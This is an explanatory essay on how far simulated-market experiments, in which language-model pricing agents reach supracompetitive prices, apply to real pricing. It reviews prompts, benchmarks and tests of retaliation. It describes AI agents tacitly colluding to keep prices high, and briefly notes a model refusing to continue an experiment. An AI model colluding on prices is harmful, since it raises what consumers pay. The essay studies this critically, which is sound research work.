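# How far simulated-market experiments on collusion by language-model agents apply to real pricing

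## What the experiments test and what external validity means

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. Economists and competition authorities worry that such software could learn tacit collusion without anyone telling it to. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion by software would largely escape it.

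Researchers have recently used language models to study collusion. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and writes text in reply. A pricing agent is a language model, together with its instructions (the prompt), memory and data feed, that sets a price for one seller. Researchers let a few pricing agents compete in a simulated market and often find prices above the competitive level. A deployed pricing agent is one that a firm uses to set prices for real customers. How far the simulation results apply to deployed pricing agents depends partly on what the simulated market contains and partly on what kind of claim the results are used to support.

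### One period of the game

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built the version that most later experiments vary. Two sellers each offer one product. A run, meaning one complete play of the game, lasts 300 periods, and a period goes like this:

1. For each seller, a program assembles a prompt. It contains the goal (maximize long-run profit), the cost of one unit, a warning against prices above some ceiling, and a record of the last 100 periods with every seller's prices and the seller's own sales and profits. It also contains notes that the same agent wrote one period earlier, because a language model retains nothing between calls.
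2. Each model writes out its reasoning, fresh notes for the next period, and a price. Neither model has the other's new price when it chooses.
3. The program feeds both prices into a demand formula, which returns the number of units each seller sells.
4. Each seller's profit is its price minus its unit cost, times the units sold. The program adds the results to the record and the next period begins.

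The agents never receive the demand formula, and they can communicate only through their prices. They set those prices at the same time, in what economists call a Bertrand game. The game is repeated, which matters more than any other feature of the set-up because a seller can respond to a rival's price cut only if there is a later round.

### Logit demand

In the simplest Bertrand game the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every buyer. The standard experiment uses logit demand instead, a formula that divides buyers smoothly among the sellers and the option of not buying. If seller $i$ charges $p_i$, it sells

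$$q_i=\beta\,\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

units, where $n$ is the number of sellers. It helps to read each exponential as a score. A seller's share of the buyers is its own score divided by the sum of all the scores, including the score for buying nothing.

In the usual setup, every product has quality $a_i$ = 2 and unit cost $c$ = 1. The outside option $a_0$ is 0, which gives "buy nothing" a score of exactly 1, the same as a product priced at 2. The scale $\beta$ is 100, equivalent to 100 potential buyers arriving each period (the formula allows fractions of a buyer). Differentiation $\mu$, which determines how strongly buyers react to price, is 0.25. At this value, a price cut of about 0.17 doubles a product's score, and a smaller $\mu$ would make buyers more sensitive. If both sellers charge 1.50, each sells 46.8 units and about 6 buyers buy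 nothing. If one seller then cuts its price to 1.40, it sells 56.8 units and its rival sells 38.1.

How far the best collusive price sits above the competitive price depends on the value the researchers chose for the outside option. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that without an outside option the best collusive price is infinite. Buyers would have to buy from somebody, so sellers who raised their prices together would lose no sales.

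### The two benchmarks

Write $s$ for one seller's share of the potential buyers. If the seller raises its price by a tiny amount, it gains that amount on every unit it still sells, a gain proportional to $s$. It also loses some buyers. Under logit demand the loss of share per unit of price is $s(1-s)/\mu$, and each lost buyer costs the seller its margin $p-c$. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel:

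$$s=(p-c)\,\frac{s(1-s)}{\mu}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=c+\frac{\mu}{1-s}=1+\frac{0.25}{1-s}.$$

When all sellers' prices satisfy this equation, no seller can gain by changing only its own price. These are the one-shot Nash prices, which the experiments use as the competitive benchmark. They are above cost because the products differ a little, so a seller can charge slightly more than its rivals without losing all its customers.

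The other benchmark is the joint-profit price, which maximizes the sellers' total profit as if one owner controlled them all. Such an owner would not mind buyers switching from one product to another and would count only those who stop buying. The derivation is the same, except that the share of all sellers together, $S=ns$, takes the place of $s$:

$$p=1+\frac{0.25}{1-S}.$$

Shares depend on prices, so both equations have the price on both sides and must be solved numerically, but a solution is easy to check. With two sellers at 1.473, each score is 8.23 and each share is 8.23/17.47, or 0.471. Then 0.25/0.529 is 0.473, which equals the price minus the cost of 1. With two sellers at 1.925, each score is 1.35 and the combined share is 2.70/3.70, or 0.730. Then 0.25/0.270 is 0.925, which again equals the price minus cost. Each seller's profit is 22.29 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the joint-profit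 price, while the number of buyers who go without rises from about 6 to 27. The margins at the two prices are consistent with those Calvano and colleagues give for the same values, about 47 percent over cost under competition and about twice that under perfect collusion.

| Sellers | One-shot Nash price | Profit per seller | Joint-profit price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 22.29 | 1.92 | 33.75 |
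| 3 | 1.37 | 12.02 | 2.00 | 25.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 8.15 | 2.05 | 20.11 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 6.15 | 2.10 | 16.94 |

(The joint-profit price for three sellers needs no computer. At a price of 2 all three products and the outside option score 1, the sellers together hold three quarters of the buyers, and 0.25/0.25 is 1.)

The gap between the benchmarks widens as sellers enter. The Nash price falls towards 1.25, its limit as each seller's market share approaches zero, while the joint-profit price rises because a wider range of products keeps more buyers from leaving without buying. Raw prices from markets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. For example, a price of 1.45 is slightly below the Nash price with two sellers and clearly above it with five.

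The same numbers explain why collusion needs the threat of a response. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one of them cuts to 1.66, its best reply. It earns 41.17 that period instead of 33.75, and its rival drops to about 20. In a single round the cut pays. If the cut sends both sellers back to the Nash price for good, however, the one-time gain of 7.42 costs the cutter 11.46 in every later period. The seller does better to hold its price as long as it values the next period's profit at no less than

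$$\frac{41.17-33.75}{41.17-22.29}\approx 0.39$$

of this period's. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 percent. A seller that looks even moderately far ahead can rationally keep its price up, provided it expects retaliation.

### The price and profit indices

To compare runs, researchers place the outcome on a scale between the benchmarks. The profit index is

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}},$$

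where $\bar\pi$ is average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is profit at the one-shot Nash price and $\pi^M$ is profit at the joint-profit price. Zero is the competitive outcome and 1 is perfect collusion. The price index applies the same scale to prices. Both indices ignore the unit of currency, which is convenient because Fish and colleagues multiply all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case a language model reacts to the size of the numbers.

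If two sellers both charge 1.70, the price index is (1.70 − 1.47)/(1.92 − 1.47), or about 0.50. Each seller earns 30.42, so the profit index is (30.42 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29), or 0.71. Half of the price increase brings in well over half of the extra profit because profit flattens near its peak. If both charge 2.20, the price index is 1.61, but the profit index is only 0.53 because the sellers have raised the price past the profit peak and lost too many buyers.

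A profit index of 0.53 might come from cautious collusion or from two agents that are bad at pricing. A supracompetitive price is any price above the one-shot Nash price, whatever the cause, while calling it collusion also makes a claim about the cause.

### Where the design came from, and why people doubted it

Calvano and colleagues devised this market to study Q-learning, an older and much simpler kind of artificial intelligence. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

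$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $s$ is the situation (not the market share, as in the earlier equations), $a$ is the price charged, $\pi$ is the profit just earned and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $\delta$, set at 0.95, is the weight given to future profits. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, the table has 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, cells. The program starts by charging random prices and experiments less over time.

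Two such programs ended up with profit indices between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning settings. At the settings the economists examined most closely, the index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The paper was influential because it also tested how trained programs responded to a price cut. The economists forced one of two programs, both charging 1.78, to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, and both prices then climbed back. The program forced to cut first ended up 3 to 4 percent worse off on average. Programs that put little weight on the future, or had no memory and so could not punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level.

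Calvano and colleagues insist on this kind of evidence because high prices alone do not prove collusion. They cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose quantities. The programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and placed no weight on future profits. Collusion makes no sense under those conditions, so the restricted output looks like a failure to learn.

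Critics have raised several objections to the Q-learning results, including how long the programs take to learn. With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which Calvano and colleagues concede would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. A firm could train its program in advance, but it might not know which rival programs to train it against. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs that had not trained together, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before it recovered. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews work by Eschenbaum and co-authors, who likewise found that competitive pricing replaced collusion once programs met opponents from outside their training. Fish and colleagues add that competitors could easily exploit Q-learning programs.

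Other critics doubted that the programs were colluding in any meaningful sense. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute the apparent collusion to the programs not experimenting well enough, rather than to any sophistication. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Asker and co-authors found much less collusion when the programs had built-in knowledge that a higher price means fewer sales. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) see little evidence that firms make much use of Q-learning for pricing.

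The complaint about training time applies much less to language models. Fish and colleagues argue that these models arrive already trained and can handle many different tasks, so a firm can use one from the first day. Their experiment placed GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, in the same simulated market as the earlier algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses the same logit game to test Q-learning, another trial-and-error rule called UCB, and language models. High prices may still reflect clumsiness, and researchers have to test for that again with each new kind of agent.

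### What the design takes for granted

The standard game has a fixed set of sellers, usually two, each with one product and the same constant costs. Demand follows the same formula in every period, and buyers remember nothing. Every seller sees every price at once and without error. No seller enters or leaves the market, runs out of stock, advertises or negotiates. All sellers normally use the same model and prompt (self-play), and no manager reviews prices before they take effect.

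Bichler and colleagues defend such simplicity. They argue that if collusion does not arise in the simple game, it may be even less likely where demand and supply fluctuate, and that if it does arise, this is a strong indication that it can occur in more complex settings too. The first claim is stronger than the second because stable demand and fully visible prices make coordination easy. A failure to collude under these conditions would therefore be informative about harder cases, but success would leave open whether collusion can occur in them. The Q-learning results support this view. When Calvano and colleagues let a seller enter and leave at random, the profit index fell below 0.60, and punishments became so mild that price cuts were often profitable. They also tested their complications only one at a time.

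### External validity

This is a problem of external validity. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) defines the term as the extent to which inferences from a study's sample apply to a broader population or to other target populations, and divides it into generalizability and transportability. Generalizability concerns the population from which the researchers drew their sample, as when a pollster reasons from 1,000 voters to the electorate. Transportability concerns a population from which the sample did not come. The pricing experiments face the problem of transportability, which is harder, because researchers write the agents themselves instead of sampling them from the pricing agents that firms use.

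Findley and colleagues list six respects in which a study can differ from its target, and all six have a counterpart in pricing:

- units: the model, prompt and memory that make up the agent
- treatments: the change under study, such as a different phrase in the prompt
- outcomes: a profit index in the experiment, the prices people pay outside it
- settings: two sellers and a logit formula, or a real market
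- time: providers replace their models, sometimes within months
- mechanisms: whatever produced the result in the experiment may be absent elsewhere

They also warn that these differences interact. A result may hold when only the date changes or only the outcome measure changes, but fail when both change together. Most experiments in this literature relax one assumption at a time, so they can miss such failures.

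Economists had much the same argument about experiments on people. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) called it a critical assumption that laboratory insights extend to the outside world. They named five things besides money that shape behaviour: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, context, who selects themselves into the situation, and the size of the stakes. Some of these apply poorly to software, but selection applies very well. An experimenter keeps whatever agent the design prescribes, whereas a firm can drop an agent that loses money, and Calvano and colleagues expect firms to dismiss badly optimizing algorithms quickly. Levitt and List also note that sophisticated parties outside the laboratory look for ways to exploit other people's odd habits, a force that is missing inside it. For example, a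 competitor who noticed that an agent rarely cuts its price could undercut it.

The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *American Psychologist* in 1983 that many experiments are not meant to generalize, so they don't have to resemble the world. An artificial finding can be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* (2023) took up this distinction and argued that social psychology had nearly stopped studying effects that do occur. Both positions seem right, and they are compatible because they concern different claims.

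### Four claims an experiment might support

The least demanding claim is that pricing agents can arrive at supracompetitive prices without being told to collude. One sound experiment is enough to establish this, even in an artificial market. But the claim covers only agents and conditions like those in the experiment, and it can be narrower than it looks. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* describes a study in which people judged food additives with hard-to-pronounce names to be more harmful. Other researchers got the same result with the original ten names but found no effect with fifty new ones. Experimenters also choose the wording of their prompts, so a finding of supracompetitive prices may depend on the wording they used.

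To show why agents set high prices, researchers need to intervene in the experiment. They can force a price cut and watch how the rival responds, as Calvano and colleagues did, or they can remove the agent's memory. The cause affects what to expect in other markets. High prices sustained by expected retaliation should last only where sellers can watch each other and meet again, whereas those that result from a mistake should last until someone at the firm runs a test.

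Other claims concern the direction in which a change pushes prices, for instance that adding sellers lowers the profit index. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, hold that most laboratory studies aim at this sort of result and that critics have judged them by the wrong standard. The direction carries over only if the outcome moves consistently one way as the factor changes and no other difference outside the laboratory reverses the effect. Levitt and List themselves, whom Kessler and Vesterlund quote, think qualitative findings are likely to generalize even where magnitudes do not. With language models, the second condition may not hold, because a phrase in the prompt that raises prices with one model might lower them with another, so the effect has to be tested on several models.

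The most demanding claim is about how large or how common the effect is in real markets. In the framework that Kessler and Vesterlund take from Falk and Heckman, a magnitude carries over only if the factor's effect is linear and separate from the effects of everything else. There is no reason to expect this in a pricing game. A profit index of 0.85 is a position between two benchmarks that change with the number of sellers and the assumed outside option, so it does not translate into a percentage increase in the price customers pay. Frequency is even harder to infer. It depends on how many firms let such agents set their prices, with which instructions and against which rivals, and simulating more periods cannot supply that information.

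## The GPT-4 duopoly experiment and its prompts

Much of the work on collusion between language-model agents builds on one experiment. Fish and colleagues ran it on GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, with two sellers (a duopoly), and have since added tests, the latest in 2026. Later researchers often copy its prompts as well as its market, so the exact wording of the prompts matters.

### Screening the models

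Before pairing sellers, Fish and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the most profitable price as the only seller. With the usual parameters, that price is about 1.80 for a seller with one product. The price that maximizes joint profit from two products is higher, 1.92, because some buyers who give up one product buy the other instead, and that sale still counts toward the joint profit. Five models each played three runs of 300 periods. A run passed if the 10th and 90th percentiles of its prices over the last 100 periods were both within 5 percent of the most profitable price.

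GPT-4 passed in all three runs, and no other model passed in any. After the first 100 periods, GPT-4 earned 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of periods. Claude Instant settled on a price in every run, but it was the wrong one. GPT-3.5 settled on a price in one run out of three, and Llama 2 never produced usable output. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its runs, and the reason it gave in one of them was that its advice could "potentially manipulate prices".

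The screening partly addresses the concern that high prices result from poor optimization, since GPT-4 can evidently find the most profitable price when that price stays fixed. With a rival in the market, the most profitable price changes as the rival's price changes. If both agents happen to raise their prices at about the same time, each loses few buyers to the other, so its record makes the higher price look more profitable than it would have been had the rival's price stayed the same. Two agents that learn from such records could end up above the one-shot Nash price without any threat of retaliation, and a test with a single seller cannot detect this.

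Fish and colleagues also tested how much the agent's notes contribute by repeating the monopoly task 12 times with the notes intact and 12 times with them erased after every period. GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes but in only 6 without them. A firm that used the same model without memory would have a noticeably worse pricing agent.

### What the agent reads

Each prompt starts with a prompt prefix, which gives the agent its goal. The prompt also sets a price ceiling by stating that no customer would pay more than a certain amount. Fish and colleagues set this amount at a random multiple, between 1.5 and 2.5, of the price that maximizes joint profit, so it falls between about 2.89 and 4.81. The ceiling discourages absurd prices without revealing which price is most profitable.

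The agent keeps two files of notes, one for plans (what to try next) and one for insights (what it has learned). New text replaces the old contents of each file, so any lesson the model doesn't copy over is lost. The model's replies are partly random, so two runs from the same starting point will differ.

The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the length of the run. The agent does not learn that its competitor is a program, let alone the same program. The instructions do not mention colluding, matching the rival or retaliating.

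Fish and colleagues print a sample record from an early run, which used a slightly different prefix. The agent opened at 1.50 and its rival at 3.75. By period 7 their prices were 1.95 and 1.90, and in period 8 both charged 1.85 and earned 33.35 each, against a maximum of 33.75. The rival's price had come down into the collusive range, and neither agent had much time in eight periods to learn how the other retaliates. One run proves very little, but it raises the possibility that agents start high for reasons unrelated to strategy.

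### Two endings to the same instruction

All the prefixes in the main experiments begin with a common text, P0, which asks the model to help a user set a price and makes long-run profit its top priority. Fish and colleagues used P0 alone for the screening. For the duopoly they added one of two endings. Both open by telling the agent to "explore many different pricing strategies", and then they diverge:

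- **P1** has the agent explore while "keeping in mind your primary goal of maximizing profit", and concludes that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- **P2** allows "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes". It reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and asks it to settle on a strategy only when it is confident that no other earns more.

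Neither ending seems to invite price fixing, and a shopkeeper could easily write either. Only P2 states that a lower price sells more. To test whether this information explains the difference in behaviour, Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents with each prefix whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more product. Agents with each prefix answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials. Since the P1 agents gave this answer without being told it, the difference in behaviour presumably comes from what the prompt emphasizes.

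The endings of P1 and P2 differ in at least three ways: P1 repeats the profit goal and warns against harming it, P2 encourages risk, and P2 mentions undercutting. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. It also didn't test P0 alone in the duopoly, so it is unclear whether P1 raises prices, P2 lowers them, or both.

### Prices and profits

Fish and colleagues played 21 runs with each ending, always in self-play, and averaged prices and profits over the last 50 periods. Under P2, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit was 28.6 per seller. This gives a price index of about 0.48 and a profit index of about 0.55, roughly halfway between competition and perfect collusion. Under P1, prices were significantly higher and in some runs exceeded the price that maximizes joint profit. P1 sellers also earned more, close to the most the two could earn together.

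In the sample plans that Fish and colleagues publish, several P1 agents mention keeping their prices between 2.24 and 2.33, well above 1.92, in markets where the unit cost is 1. One wrote in period 108 that 2.24 had brought its highest profits so far. If both sellers charge 2.25, the demand formula gives each a profit of 26.5. If one cut its price to 1.75, it would earn about 50 while the other stayed at 2.25. Even if the other matched the cut immediately and permanently, each would earn 31.7, still more than 26.5. Two competent colluders would not choose 2.25, so at least the top of the P1 range looks like a mistake about where profit peaks. A real seller might make the same mistake, but it would have a reason to correct it whatever its rival did.

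*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated both conditions with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, again with 21 runs each. P1 still produced significantly higher prices and profits than P2, but only about 5 percent of the P1 runs exceeded the joint-profit price. The P2 average fell below the one-shot Nash price, so the finding that both prompts lead to supracompetitive prices did not carry over to the second model.

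### Planted sentences

Language models write down their plans, so they offer evidence about why prices are high that earlier pricing programs could not. Over the 42 runs, the agents wrote 88,419 sentences of plans. Fish and colleagues picked out the few that mention a price war and used a second model to judge whether each was closer in meaning to avoiding one or to starting one. In a 2025 talk, they reported that plans to avoid a price war were 1.5 times as likely to come from P1 as from P2.

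This is only a correlation, and a model's written reasoning need not be what drives its price. So Fish and colleagues intervened in the text:

1. They took a finished run and returned it to its state just before one of periods 2 to 13.
2. They replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence, for example one about avoiding drastic price drops so as to prevent a price war, and emptied its insights file.
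3. They let the model choose a price again and compared it with the price from the original run.

They did this 3,024 times with sentences about price wars and 4,032 times with sentences about undercutting the competitor. The average changes in price were:

| Planted sentence | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

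Fish and colleagues put each overall effect at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. An effect of 0.039 is about 9 percent of the 0.45 gap between the one-shot Nash price and the joint-profit price. Each kind of sentence had a larger effect in the runs whose prompt leaned the other way. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that P1 already disposes the agent to avoid price wars and P2 to undercut.

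The agent loses its insights when it receives the new plan, a weakness of the method that the researchers acknowledge. Comparing the two treatments largely addresses this problem because both erase the same notes at the same points in the same runs. The erasure therefore cannot explain why prices end up 0.077 apart.

It is less clear what the effect shows about strategy. The paper's example of the planted text contains a direct instruction not to drop the price sharply. A model that follows its notes would set a higher price after reading it, whether or not it could work out how a rival would respond. The planted sentences therefore show that plans affect prices, which was not guaranteed, but they don't show that an expectation of retaliation was keeping prices up in the original runs, 200 or more periods later.

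Because the worry about a price war was planted, 0.039 may be a poor estimate of how much such a worry matters when the agent arrives at it by itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of changing the reasoning that models write before making a decision. One was inserting text from outside, and the other was resampling, in which the researcher has the model write many continuations and keeps those with the desired property. The inserted text had small and unstable effects by comparison. This evidence is indirect, since the tasks did not involve pricing and a plan carried over from the previous period is not quite the same as a step of reasoning.

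### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Collusion in the strict sense needs a response that makes undercutting unprofitable. Fish and colleagues looked for one in the prices themselves, with a regression of the form

$$p_t = k + g\,p_{t-1} + h\,r_{t-1} + \text{error},$$

where $p_t$ is a seller's price in period $t$, $r_{t-1}$ is its rival's price one period earlier, and $k$ is a constant for each seller in each run. The coefficient $g$ measures how sticky the seller's own price is, and $h$ how strongly it follows the rival. They used periods 101 to 300. Garra ran the same regression on the DeepSeek data.

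| Study and prompt | Own last price ($g$) | Rival's last price ($h$) |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Fish and colleagues, P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| Garra, P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| Garra, P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

With GPT-4, both coefficients are positive and larger under P1, the prompt that led to higher prices, although the response to the rival's price under P2 is only marginally significant. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that is steeper under P1. In such a scheme, an agent responds to a rival's low price with low prices of its own, and this response fades over several periods.

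A positive $h$ is weak evidence of punishment, though, because a seller that cares only about the current period's profit would also produce one. When a rival cuts its price, the price that maximizes this period's profit falls too. In the standard market, the best reply to 1.92 is 1.66 and the best reply to 1.47 is 1.47, so such a seller cuts its price by roughly 0.4 for every 1 that its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026) make this objection in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and put the figure between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They also ran the protocol on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the goal changed so that only the current period counted. Such an agent has no reason to punish its rival, yet the regression gave a coefficient of 0.21, twice the GPT-4 figure under P1.

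Taken literally, the GPT-4 coefficients are too small to deter a seller from cutting its price. If a rival cuts its price permanently, the P1 coefficients imply that the agent eventually lowers its own by 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or 0.20, per unit of the rival's cut. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one drops to 1.66 permanently, the other would gradually lower its price by about 0.05, and the seller that cut would keep earning about 39 per period instead of 33.75. This reading may understate the deterrent, because the regression averages over ordinary small price movements and is poorly suited to detecting whether an agent might react far more sharply to a large cut.

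Garra's results also indicate that sellers can follow a rival's price without keeping prices high. With DeepSeek, the response to the rival was larger under P2, where prices averaged below the Nash level. The two sellers' prices moved closely together, in many runs near the competitive benchmark.

A better test, which Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learning programs, is to force a price cut and observe the response. Tran and Yu adapted it to language models by cloning a running market. They override one seller's price for one period in one copy and leave the other copy undisturbed, using the same random draws in both as far as the software allows. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1. A response well above 0.4 is more than short-run profit would justify.

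Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4. Of the models they tried under this protocol, GPT-5.2 matched a 10 percent price cut almost exactly (1.01), but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs. The gpt-oss models priced near the Nash level. Open models wrote about price wars in up to 16 percent of their responses but never waged one. So it remains unknown whether the original GPT-4 agents would have punished a price cut.

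### The robustness tests

Fish and colleagues varied their design in several ways and found supracompetitive outcomes each time. Some variations move much further towards a real market than others.

One set of runs added demand shocks by randomly setting the outside option to −0.05, 0 or 0.05 each period, and the prompt included a warning that market conditions were constantly changing. Prices were still supracompetitive under both prompts, and higher under P1. This makes it more plausible that the result would hold under ordinary day-to-day variation in demand, but the shocks were small. When both sellers charge the joint-profit price, each sells 36.5 units in a normal period and between 34.4 and 38.4 in the others. At the Nash price, sales vary by about 1 percent. The agents also still saw every price exactly. Demand noise mostly hinders collusion when sellers cannot see each other's prices,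 because a seller whose sales drop then cannot tell a rival's secret price cut from weak demand.

**Unequal quality.** In this test, one product had quality 2.75 and the other 2, with the same unit cost. This was the largest of the changes to the market. At equal prices, the better product has about 20 times the other's score in the demand formula. At the Nash prices (about 1.86 for the better product and 1.34 for the other), it attracts 71 percent of potential buyers against 27 percent. Under either prompt, both sellers priced above their own competitive benchmarks, and the better product cost more and earned more. The difference between P1 and P2 was only marginally significant, with 12 runs per prompt. The test brings the experiment closer to markets in which a strong brand faces a cheaper alternative. This adds some weight to the result, since unequal sellers usually find it harder to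 settle on a common price.

Competing firms are unlikely to write identical instructions, although Fish and colleagues point out that they might end up with the same ones if both picked the same ready-made pricing assistant from an online store. The study included 21 runs in which one seller used prompt P1 and the other used P2, with the same model on both sides. Both prices stayed above the Nash level. The P1 seller charged more than its rival but less than P1 sellers charge each other, and the P2 seller earned significantly more than the P1 seller. The result resembles a long-running price cut that the rival only partly matches. It suggests that P1's higher prices may not last outside the laboratory, because a firm that saw its competitor earning more could rewrite its prompt. Whether it should depends on whether P2 earns more against P1 than P1 earns against itself, which the significance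 tests do not cover.

An earlier version of the study, from March 2024, also paired the agents with a Q-learning program. Over 300 periods such a program is still experimenting and picks prices almost at random, so the agents could not collude with it. They still priced above the Nash level. If a rival's price averages well above Nash, so does the best reply to it (the best reply to 1.70, for example, is 1.57). A supracompetitive price can therefore arise without collusion.

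A seller that cares little about the future should be less deterred by retaliation and cut its price. To test this, Fish and colleagues wrote P3, which keeps the ending of P2 but tells the agent to maximize profit across many periods while always preferring early profit to late profit. In 12 runs the average price was 1.685, against 1.689 under P2, and profits were also almost the same.

P3's instruction to prefer early profit most naturally applies to a firm that is short of cash or a manager with a quarterly target, but it doesn't specify how strong the preference should be. In this market, collusion is rational for any seller that values next period's profit at 39 percent or more of this period's. An agent could therefore obey P3, discount by 1 percent a period, and keep its price high. The later experiments that give agents a numerical discount factor test the effect of impatience more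 precisely.

Plans written under P3 were 1.8 times as likely as P2 plans to express concern about price wars, and at least as likely as P1 plans. If that concern were a main cause of high prices, P3 prices should have been closer to P1 prices than they were. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to reason about it more, and that this offset the instruction to discount the future. That may be right, but it requires two unmeasured effects to have cancelled almost perfectly. Alternatively, talk of price wars may be only loosely connected to the price the model chooses.

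The last test replaced posted prices with a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that each valued at $v$. In the one-shot equilibrium both bid $v$ and earn nothing, so colluding means bidding low. The prompts again differed by one true statement. One included the reminder that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits", and the other that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction".

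Agents with the first reminder earned 0.115$v$ per round on average, so the winner paid about 0.77$v$. Bidders who colluded perfectly would take turns winning for almost nothing and earn close to 0.5$v$ each. Agents with the second reminder bid almost their full value and earned 0.006$v$. The result makes similar behaviour more plausible in procurement or online advertising, where firms already bid by software, and the agents saw after each round what bid would have won, as bidders do in Google's advertising auctions. It is also the clearest case of the outcome depending on wording, because agents with the second reminder hardly colluded. Low bids are weak evidence of strategy in this game, because against a rival that bids $v$, bidding $v$ or less earns zero, so an agent loses nothing by trying a low bid.

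### "Equally, if not more so"

Fish and colleagues argue in their discussion that earlier worries about collusion by pricing algorithms apply "equally, if not more so" to language models. They also concede that their economic environment is simple and leaves out many real-world complexities, and that they study a single fixed time horizon.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. The first compares two kinds of algorithm in the same simple market, so the market's simplicity does not undermine the comparison. On speed, language models give more cause for concern. They reached high prices within 300 periods, while Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 on average. For a seller that changes its price daily, 300 periods is ten months, and for one that changes it hourly, less than two weeks. A rerun of P1 with GPT-5.2 also produced high prices, so they are not peculiar to GPT-4.

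Fish and colleagues also argue that several merchants could each act in good faith and still end up with high prices. A merchant worried about the law might ask the model whether it would collude, and when the researchers asked ChatGPT, it said it would not, an assurance that a Q-learning program does not give.

On two other points the comparison favours language models less. A standard objection to Q-learning was that competitors could exploit it, and the P1 seller's poor results against P2 suggest that the same is true of at least some language-model agents. The evidence of punishment is also weaker. Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts and recorded the retaliation, whereas the evidence for GPT-4 rests on planted sentences and a regression coefficient that a seller that ignores the future can also produce. "Equally" seems fair about whether high prices can arise without instructions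 to collude. "More so" is convincing about how easily a firm could put such an agent to work, but much less convincing about whether the agent would hold its price against a competitor determined to undercut it.

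## Personas, moral training and the language of the prompt

P1 and P2 describe the same assistant with the same goal and differ only in emphasis. Other researchers kept the market unchanged but made larger changes to the agent. Some gave it a persona in the prompt, one group retrained the model on explicit preferences, and two researchers in Brazil translated its instructions.

### A sentence of character

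A persona is a line or two of the prompt that gives the model a role or a style. Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, were early to try personas with GPT-4 sellers. *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) prints the wording. The "active" seller is told "You are encouraged to actively explore your price to get more profit", while the "aggressive" seller is encouraged to "adjust your price aggressively" instead.

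Aggressive sellers reacted to even small undercuts, and price wars followed. When one seller's unit cost was 2 and the other's was 5, active sellers settled between the competitive price and the joint-profit price, while aggressive ones alternated between collusion and price wars. Sellers with no persona hardly experimented, and Han and colleagues could barely see a trend in these sellers' prices. An agent without a persona seems to stay near its starting price, so it is not a neutral test of what the market would do by itself.

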